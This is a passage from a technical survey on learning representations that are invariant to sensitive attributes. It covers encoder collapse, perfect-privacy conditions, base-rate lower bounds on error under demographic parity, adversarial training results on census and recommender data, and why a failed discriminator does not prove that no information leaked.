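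Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*. The probabilities P(a | x) form a matrix with one column for each value of X. If this matrix is invertible and the encoder receives only X, a representation with zero information about A also has zero information about X, and hence about the task.

The size of the difference between the groups does not matter. If the rates were 50.1% and 49.9% in two equally large groups, X would contain only about three millionths of a bit about A, but removing all of it would still destroy the whole bit of information in X. Zamani and colleagues use cases like this to argue for allowing a small amount of leakage.

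An uninformative representation can also be optimal at a finite λ. Suppose the task is to predict X itself with logarithmic loss, again with equal groups. The optimal encoder then releases X unchanged when λ is below H(X) / I(X;A), and outputs nothing informative above that threshold. The threshold is about 34 for rates of 60% and 40%, and about 347,000 for 50.1% and 49.9%. At λ = 1,000, the optimal encoder therefore removes all information about X in the first case but releases X unchanged in the second.

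### When an informative output exists

Now let X take three values, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in group 0 and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in group 1. An encoder that outputs "yes" for the middle value and "no" for the other two outputs "yes" for 30% of each group, so its output is independent of A but not constant. If the groups are the same size, it keeps 0.88 of the 1.58 bits in X. No encoder that receives only X can keep more while its output stays independent of A, because independence requires the first and third values to produce the same outputs with the same probabilities.

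Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, give the general condition for finite data, citing earlier work for the proof. They call it "perfect privacy" when an output is independent of a private variable but still informative about the data. If the encoder receives only X, this is possible if and only if the columns of the matrix of P(a | x) are linearly dependent. In other words, there must be weights v(x), not all zero, such that

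Σ v(x) P(a | x) = 0 for every group a, summed over the values x.

The weights v(x) always add up to zero. In the three-value example, group 1 makes up 2/7, 1/2 and 5/7 of the people with each value, and the weights are 1, −2 and 1. An encoder built from these weights outputs 1 with probability ½ + t · v(x) / (2p(x)) and otherwise 0, where t is a small number and p(x) is the share of people with value x. The people with output 1 then have the distribution p(x) + t · v(x), and those with output 0 have p(x) − t · v(x). The two sets have different distributions of X but the same mix of groups.

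With two groups, each column has two entries, and any three such columns are linearly dependent. More generally, an informative invariant output exists whenever the data have more distinct values than the attribute. *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017) decomposes the dependence between the two variables into components and gives an equivalent condition, that the smallest component is zero. Records about people usually have far more than two possible values, so with a binary attribute the constant is almost never the only invariant output.

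The encoder may have to randomise, though, to keep any information about the data without revealing the private variable. Rassouli and Gündüz give an example with a binary private variable and data that take four values, with an entropy of 1.75 bits. No way of merging the four values into two or more classes gives every class the same mix of groups, so a deterministic encoder would have to be constant. A randomised encoder with three outputs, which they find by linear programming, keeps 0.91 bits.

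Counting values does not help when the attribute is continuous. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that if the private variable and the data are two correlated normal variables, an encoder that receives only the data must discard everything to reveal nothing about the private variable. A second data column can let the encoder keep some information. If all three variables are jointly normal, some weighted sum of the two columns is uncorrelated with the private variable and therefore independent of it.

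An invariant output that keeps information about X may still be useless for a given task. In the three-value example, suppose the label is positive for none of the people with the first value, half of those with the middle value and all of those with the third. With equal groups, half of the people are positive whether or not they have the middle value, so the invariant output, which reports only whether X took the middle value, carries no information about the label. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar, 2026) gives a condition for an invariant output to be informative about a label Y, but the condition is stricter than necessary. For example, it fails when the label is whether X took the third value, although the invariant output then carries 0.23 bits about the label. An invariant output can be informative about Y exactly when at least one set of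 weights that satisfies the equation above does not satisfy it with P(y | x) in place of P(a | x).

### Encoders that receive the attribute

An encoder that receives A as well as X has more ways to make Z independent of A. In the earlier example, X is a single bit that equals 1 for 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1. The encoder can leave the bits of group 0 unchanged and, in group 1, keep each 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise change it to 0. Z then equals 1 for 40% of each group, so it is independent of A. If the groups are the same size, Z matches X for 90% of people.

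A code with three outputs does better. It gives "high" to 40% of each group, "middle" to 20% and "low" to 40%:

- In group 1, two thirds of the people with X = 1 get "high" and one third get "middle", while everyone with X = 0 gets "low".
- In group 0, everyone with X = 1 gets "high", while one third of the people with X = 0 get "middle" and two thirds get "low".

Zamani and colleagues use the functional representation lemma, a standard result. It guarantees that any discrete data X can be encoded as an output that is independent of the group A, yet allows anyone who also knows A to recover X exactly. If X and A are jointly normal, the encoder can subtract the average of X for each value of A, which leaves a remainder independent of A.

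Sometimes X can be recovered from a representation only with the help of A. Consider an encoder whose output Z is X in group 1 and 1 − X in group 0. Z equals 1 for 60% of each group, so it is invariant. Half of the people with Z = 1 have X = 1, and so do half of those with Z = 0, so a downstream predictor that receives only Z can learn nothing about X.

| Encoder for the single bit | I(Z;A) | I(Z;X) | I(Z;X) when A is known |
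|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps a 1 with probability 2/3 in group 1 | 0 | 0.61 bits | 0.70 bits |
| Three outputs | 0 | 0.80 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Swaps the bit in group 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 bits |

Giving the encoder A has drawbacks. Two people with the same X can get different vectors because of their group. Under the first randomised code, anyone with X = 1 and Z = 0 must belong to group 1, so a firm that already has X can identify some people's group from the vector. The encoder also needs A for every new person. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), which studies how to remove a concept such as gender from existing vectors, withholds the attribute from its encoder for this reason.

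The encoders in Xie et al. and Song et al. take the attribute as an input. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (Kairouz, Liao et al., 2019) allows the encoder to take either X alone or both X and A, and reports that access to both generally removes the dependence better. Bose and Hamilton's lookup table is an intermediate case. It has no gender input, but training adjusts each user's vector separately, using a discriminator loss that depends on that user's gender.

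### Safeguards against collapse

The simplest safeguard is a task loss, which penalises a constant encoder by the difference between L_const and the loss an informative encoder can achieve. Designers must know the task in advance, and the task loss protects only information relevant to that task. It also cannot produce an encoder that is both informative and invariant if the data do not allow one. In the single-bit example, a large enough λ still leads to a constant or to noise.

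A reconstruction term requires a decoder to rebuild X from Z, so it amounts to a task loss with X as the label. This suits an owner who does not know what the vectors will be used for. *REFINE* (2026), which learns representations of trajectories, includes a short proof that this term penalizes a constant representation. If Z is constant, the decoder can output only one value, and the mean of the data minimizes the squared error. The error is then the variance of X, which is positive unless everyone has the same data.

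*RECTOR* (2026), which learns representations of emotional and cognitive states, uses the same calculation to argue that a reconstruction loss drives a model away from collapse, but this claim is too strong. As with the pure-noise encoder in the previous section, the slope of the loss is zero when the encoder is constant and the decoder always outputs the mean, so training that reaches this point exactly can stay there even though the loss is high.

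The choice of reconstruction term also matters. Song and colleagues maximise the information Z gives about X when A is known, and pass A to the decoder. In the table above, the code with three outputs and the code that swaps the bit both reach the maximum of 0.97 bits. This objective therefore excludes the constant but does not distinguish between these two codes, although the first gives a downstream predictor 0.80 bits about X and the second gives it none. Training a neural network may well produce the first code, because networks tend to give similar inputs similar outputs, but the objective does not require this.

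The encoders in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* have the same weakness. They match each group's records one-to-one with a common set of vectors, and when all records are equally likely, any such matching satisfies the criterion. The same vector could then represent a high income among women and a low income among men.

Kairouz and colleagues instead impose an explicit limit on distortion. Their encoder minimises the adversary's success subject to

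E[d(Z, X)] ≤ D,

where d measures the distance between a person's representation and the original data, and D is a limit chosen in advance. They introduce it "to avoid the trivial solution of generating independent noise". Under squared error, any D below the variance of X rules out a constant. If D is large enough, the constraint has no effect and noise is optimal again.

The constraint fixes the fidelity and leaves the adversary with whatever information remains, which reverses the priorities of the theorem. In the single-bit example, suppose Z must agree with X for at least 75% of people and the encoder receives only X. The best it can do is flip each bit with probability 0.25. The groups then have rates of 55% and 45%, and I(Z;A) is 0.007 bits, not zero. Song and colleagues instead limit I(Z;A), a constraint the constant encoder always satisfies, and rely on the reconstruction term to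 reject that encoder.

With their constraint, Kairouz and colleagues also assume that closeness to the original data is a good measure of usefulness. Under squared error, a high-variance column counts for more than a low-variance one, even if the low-variance column matters more for later decisions. They offer a version with an added classification loss, but that version also requires knowing the task.

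### Collapse in trained models

Real data can allow representations that are nearly invariant and still informative. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained encoders on several datasets using normalizing flows (invertible networks) instead of an adversary. On the Dutch census data, their probes scored 0.52 at predicting the sensitive attribute, where chance is 0.5. The model still predicted the label with an AUC of 0.71, whereas a constant representation would give 0.5.

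Trained models can collapse even with a task loss. In *Collapse, Not Invariance*, Lysikova, Borodin and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to distinguish genuine from synthetic speech. In their adversarial runs, they trained a discriminator to detect whether a recording had been altered, for instance by added noise or a change of pitch, and trained the encoder to prevent this. The attribute to be hidden was a technical condition, not a social group. The alterations were random and unrelated to whether the speech was genuine, so hiding them did not require discarding information about the label.

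On a pre-trained detector called DF-Arena, three of the six adversarial runs collapsed, meaning that the encoder's output barely varied between recordings or did not vary at all. One of the two adversarial methods gave every recording the same score. On another detector, AASIST3, one of the six runs with an adversary collapsed, as did three of the 18 without one. One of those three used only a softened version of the usual classification loss, with no extra term acting on the representation. Lysikova and colleagues suspect that the random starting point of training mattered as much as the objective.

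Their measurements also show that a collapsed encoder can look invariant. They tracked how far a recording's vector moved when the recording was altered, and by this measure the four collapsed AASIST3 runs were the most invariant of the 24. But the average distance between vectors of different recordings was at most 0.17 in those runs and at least 1.85 in all the others. The vectors barely moved because the encoder mapped all recordings to nearly the same vector. The collapse was not total, since a probe could still distinguish genuine from synthetic speech with an AUC of about 0.66.

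Collapse also occurs in methods that erase a concept from vectors that have already been computed. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* tested several of these methods on artificial three-dimensional data with two groups. Two linear methods left the groups distinguishable. Two non-linear methods, FaRM and KRaM, mixed the groups better but moved all the vectors into a small region.

A probe can fail to predict A from a useful invariant representation as well as from a collapsed one. Training a second probe on the same vectors to predict the label or some other property of the data can show which case applies. Measuring the distance between different people's vectors takes less computation, but a small distance alone does not prove collapse, because multiplying every vector by 0.001 shrinks the distances without removing any information.

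## The cost in task accuracy

Xie and colleagues expected invariance not to reduce accuracy in their "win-win" case, but to reduce it in the competing case, where the sensitive attribute helps to predict the label. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes the competing case as a conflict between fairness, which requires predictions that stay the same when the attribute changes, and accuracy, which improves when a model uses every predictive signal, including those that depend on the attribute.

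In their fairness experiments, Xie and colleagues found little sign of a trade-off between accuracy and invariance. On Adult, a set of US census records with age as the sensitive attribute, their adversarial model predicted the label with an accuracy of 0.844, against 0.823 for the prototypes of Zemel and colleagues and 0.813 for a method based on a variational autoencoder. On 1,000 German credit records, with gender as the attribute, the figures were 0.744, 0.723 and 0.727. A logistic regression trained on the vectors predicted the attribute about as accurately as always guessing the larger group. But these results do not show that the model achieved invariance without losing accuracy, because at γ = 1 the vectors may still contain information about the attribute that a logistic regression does not detect.

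### A lower bound from base rates

Zhao and Gordon proved a bound that holds for every method. Let π₀ and π₁ be the base rates of two groups, and Err₀ and Err₁ the shares of each group that a predictor gets wrong. If the predictor satisfies demographic parity, then

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

The proof compares each group's base rate with its selection rate, the share of the group that receives a positive decision.

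- In any group, the selection rate minus the base rate equals the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives.
- The error rate is the sum of those two shares, so it is at least as large as the distance between the selection rate and the base rate.
- Under demographic parity, both groups have the same selection rate s. Hence |π₀ − π₁| ≤ |π₀ − s| + |s − π₁| ≤ Err₀ + Err₁.

Every predictor on a representation with I(Z;A) = 0 satisfies demographic parity, so the bound applies to all of them.

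Suppose 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 would repay a loan, and a lender approves 35% of each group. At best, the lender refuses people who would have repaid, who make up 15% of group 0, and approves people who would not repay, who make up 15% of group 1. The two error rates of 0.15 add up to 0.30, the difference in base rates.

Any common approval rate between 20% and 50% allows the same sum of the two groups' error rates, but the rate chosen changes how the errors are divided between the groups. At 50%, group 0 has no errors and group 1 has an error rate of 0.30. If group 1 makes up only a tenth of applicants, the overall error rate is 0.03, and a lender who looks only at that figure will hardly notice group 1's errors. Zhao and Gordon point out that a low overall error can hide a high error in a minority group. Their bound also implies that at least one group's error rate is no lower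 than half the difference in base rates, which is 0.15 here.

The bound does not depend on X, so the actual loss of accuracy can be much larger. Suppose the encoder receives only a single bit, which records whether the person would repay, and not the person's group. As in the single-bit example of the previous section, its only invariant outputs are a constant and random noise. The lender then does best by refusing everyone, with error rates of 0.50 and 0.20 in the two groups, or 0.70 in total. An encoder that also receives the group can compute the lender's decisions at the 35% approval rate and output them as Z, which lowers the total to 0.30.

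Invariance can reduce accuracy even when the base rates are equal and the bound is zero. Suppose half of each group can do a job. Everyone in group 1 passes an entry test, but in group 0 only the people who can do the job pass. If the groups are equally large, an employer who hires everyone who passes makes the right decision for 75% of applicants. The test result is again a single bit with different rates in the two groups, so an invariant encoder that receives nothing else must discard it, and accuracy falls to 50%.

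### When parity is only approximate

If the two selection rates differ by a parity gap Δ, the same argument gives

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁| − Δ.

In the lending example, a lender allowed a parity gap of 0.10 can approve 40% of group 0 and 30% of group 1, with an error rate of 0.10 in each group. Each percentage point of allowed parity gap can therefore reduce total error by up to one percentage point.

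Theorem 3.2 of Zhao and Gordon replaces the gap of one predictor with a property of the representation. Let p₀ and p₁ again be the distributions of Z in the two groups. Their total variation distance, TV(p₀, p₁), is the largest difference between the groups in the probability that Z falls in any given set, which is also the largest parity gap that any predictor on Z can have. The first version of the theorem is

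Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁| − TV(p₀, p₁).

The second version uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which equals mutual information when the groups are equally large. In that case, provided that I(Z;A) ≤ I(Y;A), it becomes

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ ½ (√I(Y;A) − √I(Z;A))², with information in bits.

A third version uses the Hellinger distance. The second version applies directly to the quantity that adversarial training is meant to reduce, but its bound is weak. In the lending example, I(Y;A) is 0.073 bits, so when I(Z;A) = 0 the second version guarantees only that the total error is at least 0.037, while the first guarantees at least 0.30.

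### Adversarial training on census records

Zhao and Gordon tested their results on Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute and an income of at least $50,000 a year as the label. They trained a network with three hidden layers on 30,162 records and tested it on 15,060. They then added an adversary that tried to predict gender from the last hidden layer, and varied the adversary's weight, which corresponds to λ.

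| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Err₀ + Err₁ | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

As the weight rose from 0.1 to 50, the error rose from 0.159 to 0.201 and the parity gap fell from 0.190 to 0.028. Nearly all of the improvement in parity had occurred by a weight of 5, when the error was 0.166. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added 3.5 percentage points of error and reduced the gap by 0.004, a reduction small enough that it could be sampling noise in a test set of this size.

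The base rates were 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, so exact parity requires a total error of at least 0.197. With a gap of 0.028, the minimum is 0.169, less than half of the 0.360 the model reached, so the lower bound does not explain the jump in error at the end. The trained model probably lost information it could have kept without widening the gap.

A constant predictor gives a useful comparison. Men made up 67.3% of the records, so predicting a low income for everyone has an error of

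0.673 × 0.310 + 0.327 × 0.113 = 0.246.

At a weight of 50, the model's error had moved halfway from the unconstrained value of 0.157 to this figure. The error rates for men and women differed by 0.112, so they were about 0.236 for men and 0.124 for women. The model was therefore slightly less accurate for women than always predicting a low income.

Zhao and Gordon measured the parity gap of one predictor, which can be small even when the vectors are not invariant. Parikh and colleagues also trained new probes on the vectors, and found larger drops in task performance when the vectors were close to invariant. The AUC for predicting the label fell from 0.89 to 0.79 on Adult, from 0.90 to 0.71 on Dutch census data, and from 0.85 to 0.67 on communities and crime records. On Taiwanese credit data it fell from 0.75 to 0.68, even though the parity gap had been only 0.07 before they imposed invariance.

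They also tried a weaker condition, which requires Z to be independent of A only among people with the same true label. It lets selection rates follow base rates, so it does not rule out a perfect predictor. With this condition, the AUC was 0.86 on Adult, 0.89 on the Dutch data and 0.85 on the crime data, which suggests that most of the loss came from forcing groups with different base rates to have the same distribution of Z.

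### Film ratings and knowledge graphs

Bose and Hamilton wanted to let users choose which attributes a recommender ignores. They trained a separate filter for each attribute, a small network that takes a user's vector and returns one from which the attribute should be harder to predict. To hide several attributes at once, the system averages the outputs of their filters. At each training step they hid a random subset of the attributes, including each with probability 0.5. After training, usually with λ = 1,000, they froze the vectors and trained new probes with the same architecture as the discriminators.

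On MovieLens-1M, the attributes were gender, age band and occupation. The table compares training without an adversary to training with the combined filters. The scores for age and occupation are micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when each person has exactly one label.

| MovieLens-1M | No adversary | Combined filters | Majority guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, AUC of probe | 0.712 | 0.511 | 0.5 |
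| Age, accuracy of probe | 0.412 | 0.313 | 0.367 |
| Occupation, accuracy of probe | 0.146 | 0.121 | 0.126 |
| Error of predicted ratings | 0.865 | 1.01 | – |

The last row is the root mean squared error on a five-point scale. Bose and Hamilton describe the increase in relative error on MovieLens and Reddit as "roughly 10%", but the increase from 0.865 to 1.01 is about 17%, or 36% in squared error. This is the increase from hiding all three attributes together, so hiding gender alone might raise the error less.

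The experiment lacks a comparison with a model that gives every user the same vector and predicts each rating from the film alone. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much personalisation remained at an error of 1.01. Bose and Hamilton also compared the model's average predicted ratings for men and women on each film and found that the differences shrank sharply. This result is useful because it does not rely on a probe, but giving every user the same vector would remove the differences entirely.

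The probes for age and occupation scored below a majority guess, which a probe can always match by predicting the most common class for every user. With about 600 test users, the shortfall for occupation could be due to chance, but the shortfall for age (0.313 against 0.367) is probably too large. The age probe, a nine-layer network trained on about 5,400 users, probably overfitted. Its low score is therefore evidence of poor training and an unreliable measure of how much information about age the vectors still held.

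The gender probe had the same design, so this weakens the gender result too. The same failure would look like successful removal, because AUC has no majority-guess baseline to reveal it. With 600 test users, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is also at least 0.02. The fall from 0.712 to 0.511 shows that gender became much harder to predict with this kind of probe, but not that no information about gender remained.

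Bose and Hamilton trained a model to predict missing links between entities in the knowledge graph Freebase15k-237. They treated the three most common type labels, such as "award nominee", as sensitive attributes. They measured performance by mean rank, the average position of the correct entity when the model sorts the candidates by score, so lower is better.

| Freebase15k-237 | No adversary | Separate adversaries | Combined filters |
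|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of probes, three attributes | 0.97–0.99 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.77–0.81 |
| Mean rank of correct entity | 285 | 320 | 542 |

With the combined filters, the mean rank worsened from 285 to 542, while the probes still reached AUCs of 0.77 to 0.81. This is a competing case in Xie and colleagues' terms, because an entity's type helps to predict its links. An award nominee, for example, is more likely to have a link to an award. The separate adversaries removed nearly as much information with a much smaller loss in rank, but each of those models was trained to remove only one attribute.

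### Computing the trade-off curve

Any loss of accuracy in these experiments combines the loss that the data make unavoidable with the additional loss from imperfect training. To separate the two, researchers have tried to compute the best accuracy achievable at each level of dependence on the attribute. Sadeghi and Boddeti (2021), in *On the Fundamental Trade-offs in Learning Invariant Representations*, define two such trade-off curves. The label-space trade-off assumes an ideal representation that is not limited by the data X, while the data-space trade-off allows only representations computed from X. In the lending example, when the encoder received only the repayment bit, the lowest total error under exact parity was 0.30 on the label-space curve and 0.70 on the data-space curve.

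They also state that there is no trade-off if the label is independent of the attribute. This is true in label space, where the representation can be the label itself, but the entry test above is a counterexample in data space.

Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2022), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, avoid adversarial training by replacing mutual information with a measure built from covariances. Their measure, Dep(Z,A), adds up the squared covariances between each coordinate of Z and a large set of functions of A. They measure usefulness for the task in the same way and maximise

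(1 − w) · Dep(Z,Y) − w · Dep(Z,A),

where w runs from 0, which ignores invariance, towards 1, which ignores the task. Their encoder computes each coordinate of Z as a weighted sum of a person's similarities to the training examples. With this choice the problem reduces to finding the eigenvectors of a matrix, which standard algorithms solve exactly, so training cannot get stuck at a poor solution. The number of non-negative eigenvalues also gives the best number of coordinates for Z. In an artificial example with 16 classes, it fell from 15 at w = 0 to 1 as w approached 1.

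They compared their curve with adversarial training on two sets of census records, from Washington and New York, and on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. In the census data, the label was employment and the sensitive attribute was age. Adversarial training fell short of the curve on all three datasets, and its results varied widely between runs on the census data. Removing age from the encoder's input made the achievable trade-off slightly worse, which fits the earlier finding that an encoder can use the attribute to hide it.

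On the artificial data, the adversarial methods did not reach independence at any weight. An adversary trained with squared error learns only averages, and part of the attribute had the same average for all values of the data even though its distribution changed. The discriminator in Bose and Hamilton's theorem does not have this weakness, because the optimal discriminator under logarithmic loss outputs the full conditional distribution of A.

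Sadeghi and colleagues' curve is optimal only for their own measure of dependence. That measure detects every kind of dependence if the coordinates of Z and the functions of A are roughly jointly normal. Otherwise it can be zero while I(Z;A) is positive, and the curve then understates the loss in task accuracy from making Z invariant to A.

*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) extends the method to raw images and to fairness criteria that condition on the true label. For many values of w, it trains a neural network to extract features and computes the final encoding layer exactly. It then compares more than 1,000 publicly available image models with the resulting curves, and most are far from them. A network trained in small steps may miss the best features, so the curves show what one method has achieved and could lie below the true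 limit. They still show that existing models could avoid much of their loss in accuracy or fairness.

A good trade-off between accuracy and fairness on one task does not guarantee fairness on others. Luo and colleagues plotted AUC against the parity gap for several methods on health records. Three methods, including that of Madras and colleagues, had the best trade-offs on the intended task, but they consistently exceeded the permitted gap when the downstream model was built to discriminate.

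### Constraining only the predictions

An organisation that controls the final decision can penalise I(Ŷ;A) instead of I(Z;A). This cannot increase the minimum loss of accuracy, because every predictor on an invariant representation already satisfies I(Ŷ;A) = 0. For a single yes-or-no decision under exact parity, it does not reduce that minimum either, because an encoder can output the decision itself as Z. The lower bound from base rates applies to both approaches.

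The difference appears when one representation serves several tasks. Let the group A and a second variable W be independent fair coin flips. One task is to predict W, and the other is to predict a bit that equals W in group 0 and 1 − W in group 1. Each label is independent of A, so two separate predictors can both be perfect and satisfy demographic parity. Together, the two labels reveal A, since they agree exactly when A = 0. If both predictions come from one invariant vector, they can both be right for at most half of people, so their average accuracy is at most 75%. Real tasks are rarely this closely linked, but a recommender that predicts thousands of ratings from one vector has the same problem.

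*InfoCensor* (Zheng and Li, 2022) penalises both I(Z;A) and I(Ŷ;A), and tests each penalty separately. The task on UTKFace, a set of more than 23,000 face photographs, is to predict age, with gender as the sensitive attribute.

| Penalty | Accuracy for age | Average parity gap | Gender predicted from Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.12% | 0.045 | 82.20% |
| I(Z;A) only | 54.78% | 0.048 | 63.08% |
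| I(Ŷ;A) only | 55.26% | 0.041 | 79.78% |
| Both | 54.51% | 0.042 | 61.42% |

Penalising only the predictions gave slightly higher accuracy and a smaller parity gap than penalising only the vectors, but a classifier could still predict gender from the vectors almost 80% of the time. The differences in accuracy are small, and every penalised model was more accurate than the one without a penalty, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether penalties reduce accuracy. On health records with age as the attribute, penalising the vectors gave higher accuracy (82.38%) than penalising the predictions (82.24%).

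### Accuracy against biased labels

These accuracy losses are all measured against recorded labels. If those labels are biased against one group, some or all of the measured loss may not be real.

Suppose half of each group would repay a loan, but the records wrongly list 60% of group 1's repayers as defaulters. The recorded base rates are then 0.50 and 0.20, as in the lending example. A predictor that approves all and only the people who would repay approves half of each group. Measured against the records, however, its error rate is zero in group 0 and 0.30 in group 1. The sum equals the lower bound, and all of it comes from errors in the records.

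*Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) tested this idea with synthetic data, in which the true quality of each decision is known. In one of its examples, a decision-maker cares about a student's potential but can see only university grades. A fair model had lower utility than an unfair one on the biased labels. On the true labels, the two models had similar utility, and the fair model discriminated much less. These results don't show how often real records are biased in this way, because the bias was built into the simulation.

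The main reply is that some differences in base rates are real. Parikh and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, which affects few men. A screening model that flags men and women at the same rate must miss cancers in women, flag healthy men, or both. These errors harm patients, and correcting the records would not remove them. An organisation cannot distinguish this case from the loan example using recorded labels alone. It needs independent evidence about how the labels arose, such as a careful re-examination of a sample of cases.

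Even when labels are biased, demographic parity corrects only the number of positive decisions in each group and does not determine who receives them. In the loan example, suppose the lender cannot use the data to distinguish group 1's wrongly listed repayers from its true defaulters. A lender who follows the records approves 20% of the group and wrongly refuses another 30%, so the true error rate is 0.30. To approve half of the group, the lender must choose another 30% at random from the remaining 80%, of whom only three in eight would repay, and this raises the true error rate to 0.375. Parity improves true accuracy here only if the data help identify who would really repay.

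*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), which studies property tax assessments, cites research that improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or accounting for bias in existing data. According to the paper, this literature usually measures fairness by differences in error rates between groups, so these gains do not contradict the lower bound for demographic parity. Better data can reduce errors in both groups, and correcting biased labels can bring the recorded base rates closer together. But as long as the base rates differ, the total error under exact parity cannot fall below that difference, however much data is collected.

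## When the discriminator is not optimal

The theorem assumes an optimal discriminator. Real discriminators have a limited architecture, learn from a finite set of examples and get only a few updates between changes to the encoder, so the penalty on the encoder understates the information about the sensitive attribute left in Z.

### What a failed discriminator proves

Let C(D) = −E[log D(Z, A)] be the discriminator's cross-entropy, its average negative log-probability for the true group. The lowest possible cross-entropy is H(A | Z), and only the optimal discriminator reaches it. Every discriminator therefore satisfies C(D) ≥ H(A | Z), which rearranges to

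I(Z;A) ≥ H(A) − C(D).

So any discriminator gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Suppose the encoder outputs the attribute itself, Z = A, and the groups are equally large. The true information is then 0.69 nats, and the bound depends on how well the discriminator has learned the code:

| Discriminator's probability for the true group | Cross-entropy (nats) | Lower bound on I(Z;A) |
|---|---|---|
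| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | −3.91 |

All three bounds are correct, but only the first reveals the leak. If a discriminator succeeds, Z must contain information about A, but if it fails, Z may contain none or the maximum amount. In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) derive the adversarial penalty from the same identity and note that the penalty gives no upper bound on I(Z;A), though other methods can provide one.

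The bound also turns a probe's accuracy into bits. If a probe picks the right one of two equally large groups a share q of the time, assign probability q to its guess and 1 − q to the other group. Then

I(Z;A) ≥ 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits.

An accuracy of 60% proves at least 0.029 bits and an accuracy of 75% at least 0.19 bits. An accuracy of 50% proves nothing.

### An error that λ cannot remove

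Suppose the discriminator's cross-entropy on the final encoder is within ε nats of the optimum, so that C(D) ≤ H(A | Z) + ε. Its average log-probability is then at least I(Z;A) − H(A) − ε, and the encoder's total loss is at least

L_min + λ · (I(Z;A) − H(A) − ε).

No discriminator can predict A from a constant with a cross-entropy below H(A), so a constant encoder's total loss is at most L_const − λ · H(A). If the trained encoder does no worse than the constant one, then

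I(Z;A) ≤ (L_const − L_min) / λ + ε.

Raising λ shrinks the first term but not the second, because λ multiplies the discriminator's whole score, including its error. With a binary label, logarithmic loss and λ = 1,000, the first term is at most 0.0007 nats. An ε of 0.02 nats is only 3% of the entropy of a balanced binary attribute, but it is about 29 times that maximum and enough to allow the parity gap of 0.2 in the earlier lender example.

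Engineers cannot measure ε directly, because it depends on H(A | Z), the unknown quantity that the discriminator was supposed to estimate. But a better probe gives a lower bound on ε. If the probe's cross-entropy on the same vectors is 0.05 nats lower than the discriminator's, ε is at least 0.05 nats.

A larger λ can even increase ε. The encoder's loss does not penalize information that the discriminator cannot detect, whatever the value of λ. If information about A helps with the task, the encoder can lower its loss by changing that information to a form the discriminator misses, and the reduction is greater when λ is larger.

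### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the quantity that a limited discriminator does measure. Let V be a set of predictors, such as all logistic regressions or all networks with a given architecture. Each predictor f receives either a vector z or no input, written ∅, and outputs a probability for each group. Then

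H_V(A | Z) = the lowest average of −log f[Z](A) over all f in V,

H_V(A | ∅) = the lowest average of −log f[∅](A) over all f in V,

I_V(Z → A) = H_V(A | ∅) − H_V(A | Z).

The last quantity is the usable information, or predictive V-information. It measures how much better the best predictor in V does with the vector than without it. Xu and colleagues require V to include the option of ignoring the input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals I(Z;A). If V is smaller but can still output the groups' true shares of the population, usable information is at most I(Z;A).

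Their main example is an intercepted message in code. The message contains full information about the sender's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a predictor that cannot decrypt it can use none of that information. Decrypting the message therefore creates usable information, which violates the data-processing inequality. That inequality was used to prove that I(Z;A) = 0 gives demographic parity for every predictor on Z, so the proof does not carry over to I_V(Z → A) = 0.

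The 1/λ bound does carry over. If the discriminator is always the best one in V, and V can output the groups' true shares, its average log-probability is I_V(Z → A) − H(A). Comparison with a constant encoder then gives

I_V(Z → A) ≤ (L_const − L_min) / λ.

When the discriminator is limited, increasing λ removes usable information, but mutual information may remain. Xu and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, the objectives of Edwards and Storkey, Madras and colleagues, and Song and colleagues all include minimising usable information, where the discriminator's architecture determines V.

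Xu and colleagues tested whether removing the information that one family of predictors can use also removes the information that another can use. The families were two-layer networks, three-layer networks, and distance-weighted averages over training examples. They trained an encoder against each family and attacked the resulting vectors with all three, using the Adult census records with gender as the attribute, the German credit records with age, and the Heritage health records with 18 combinations of age and gender. An attacker usually extracted the least from vectors trained against its own family. In one case, an encoder trained against the weighted average produced vectors whose groups looked evenly mixed on a plot, but a two-layer network still predicted the attribute with an AUC of 0.857.

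### A code that logistic regression cannot read

Let A and B be independent fair coin flips, and let Z = (B, A xor B), where A xor B is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they are the same. The four possible vectors are equally likely:

| Z | A |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 |

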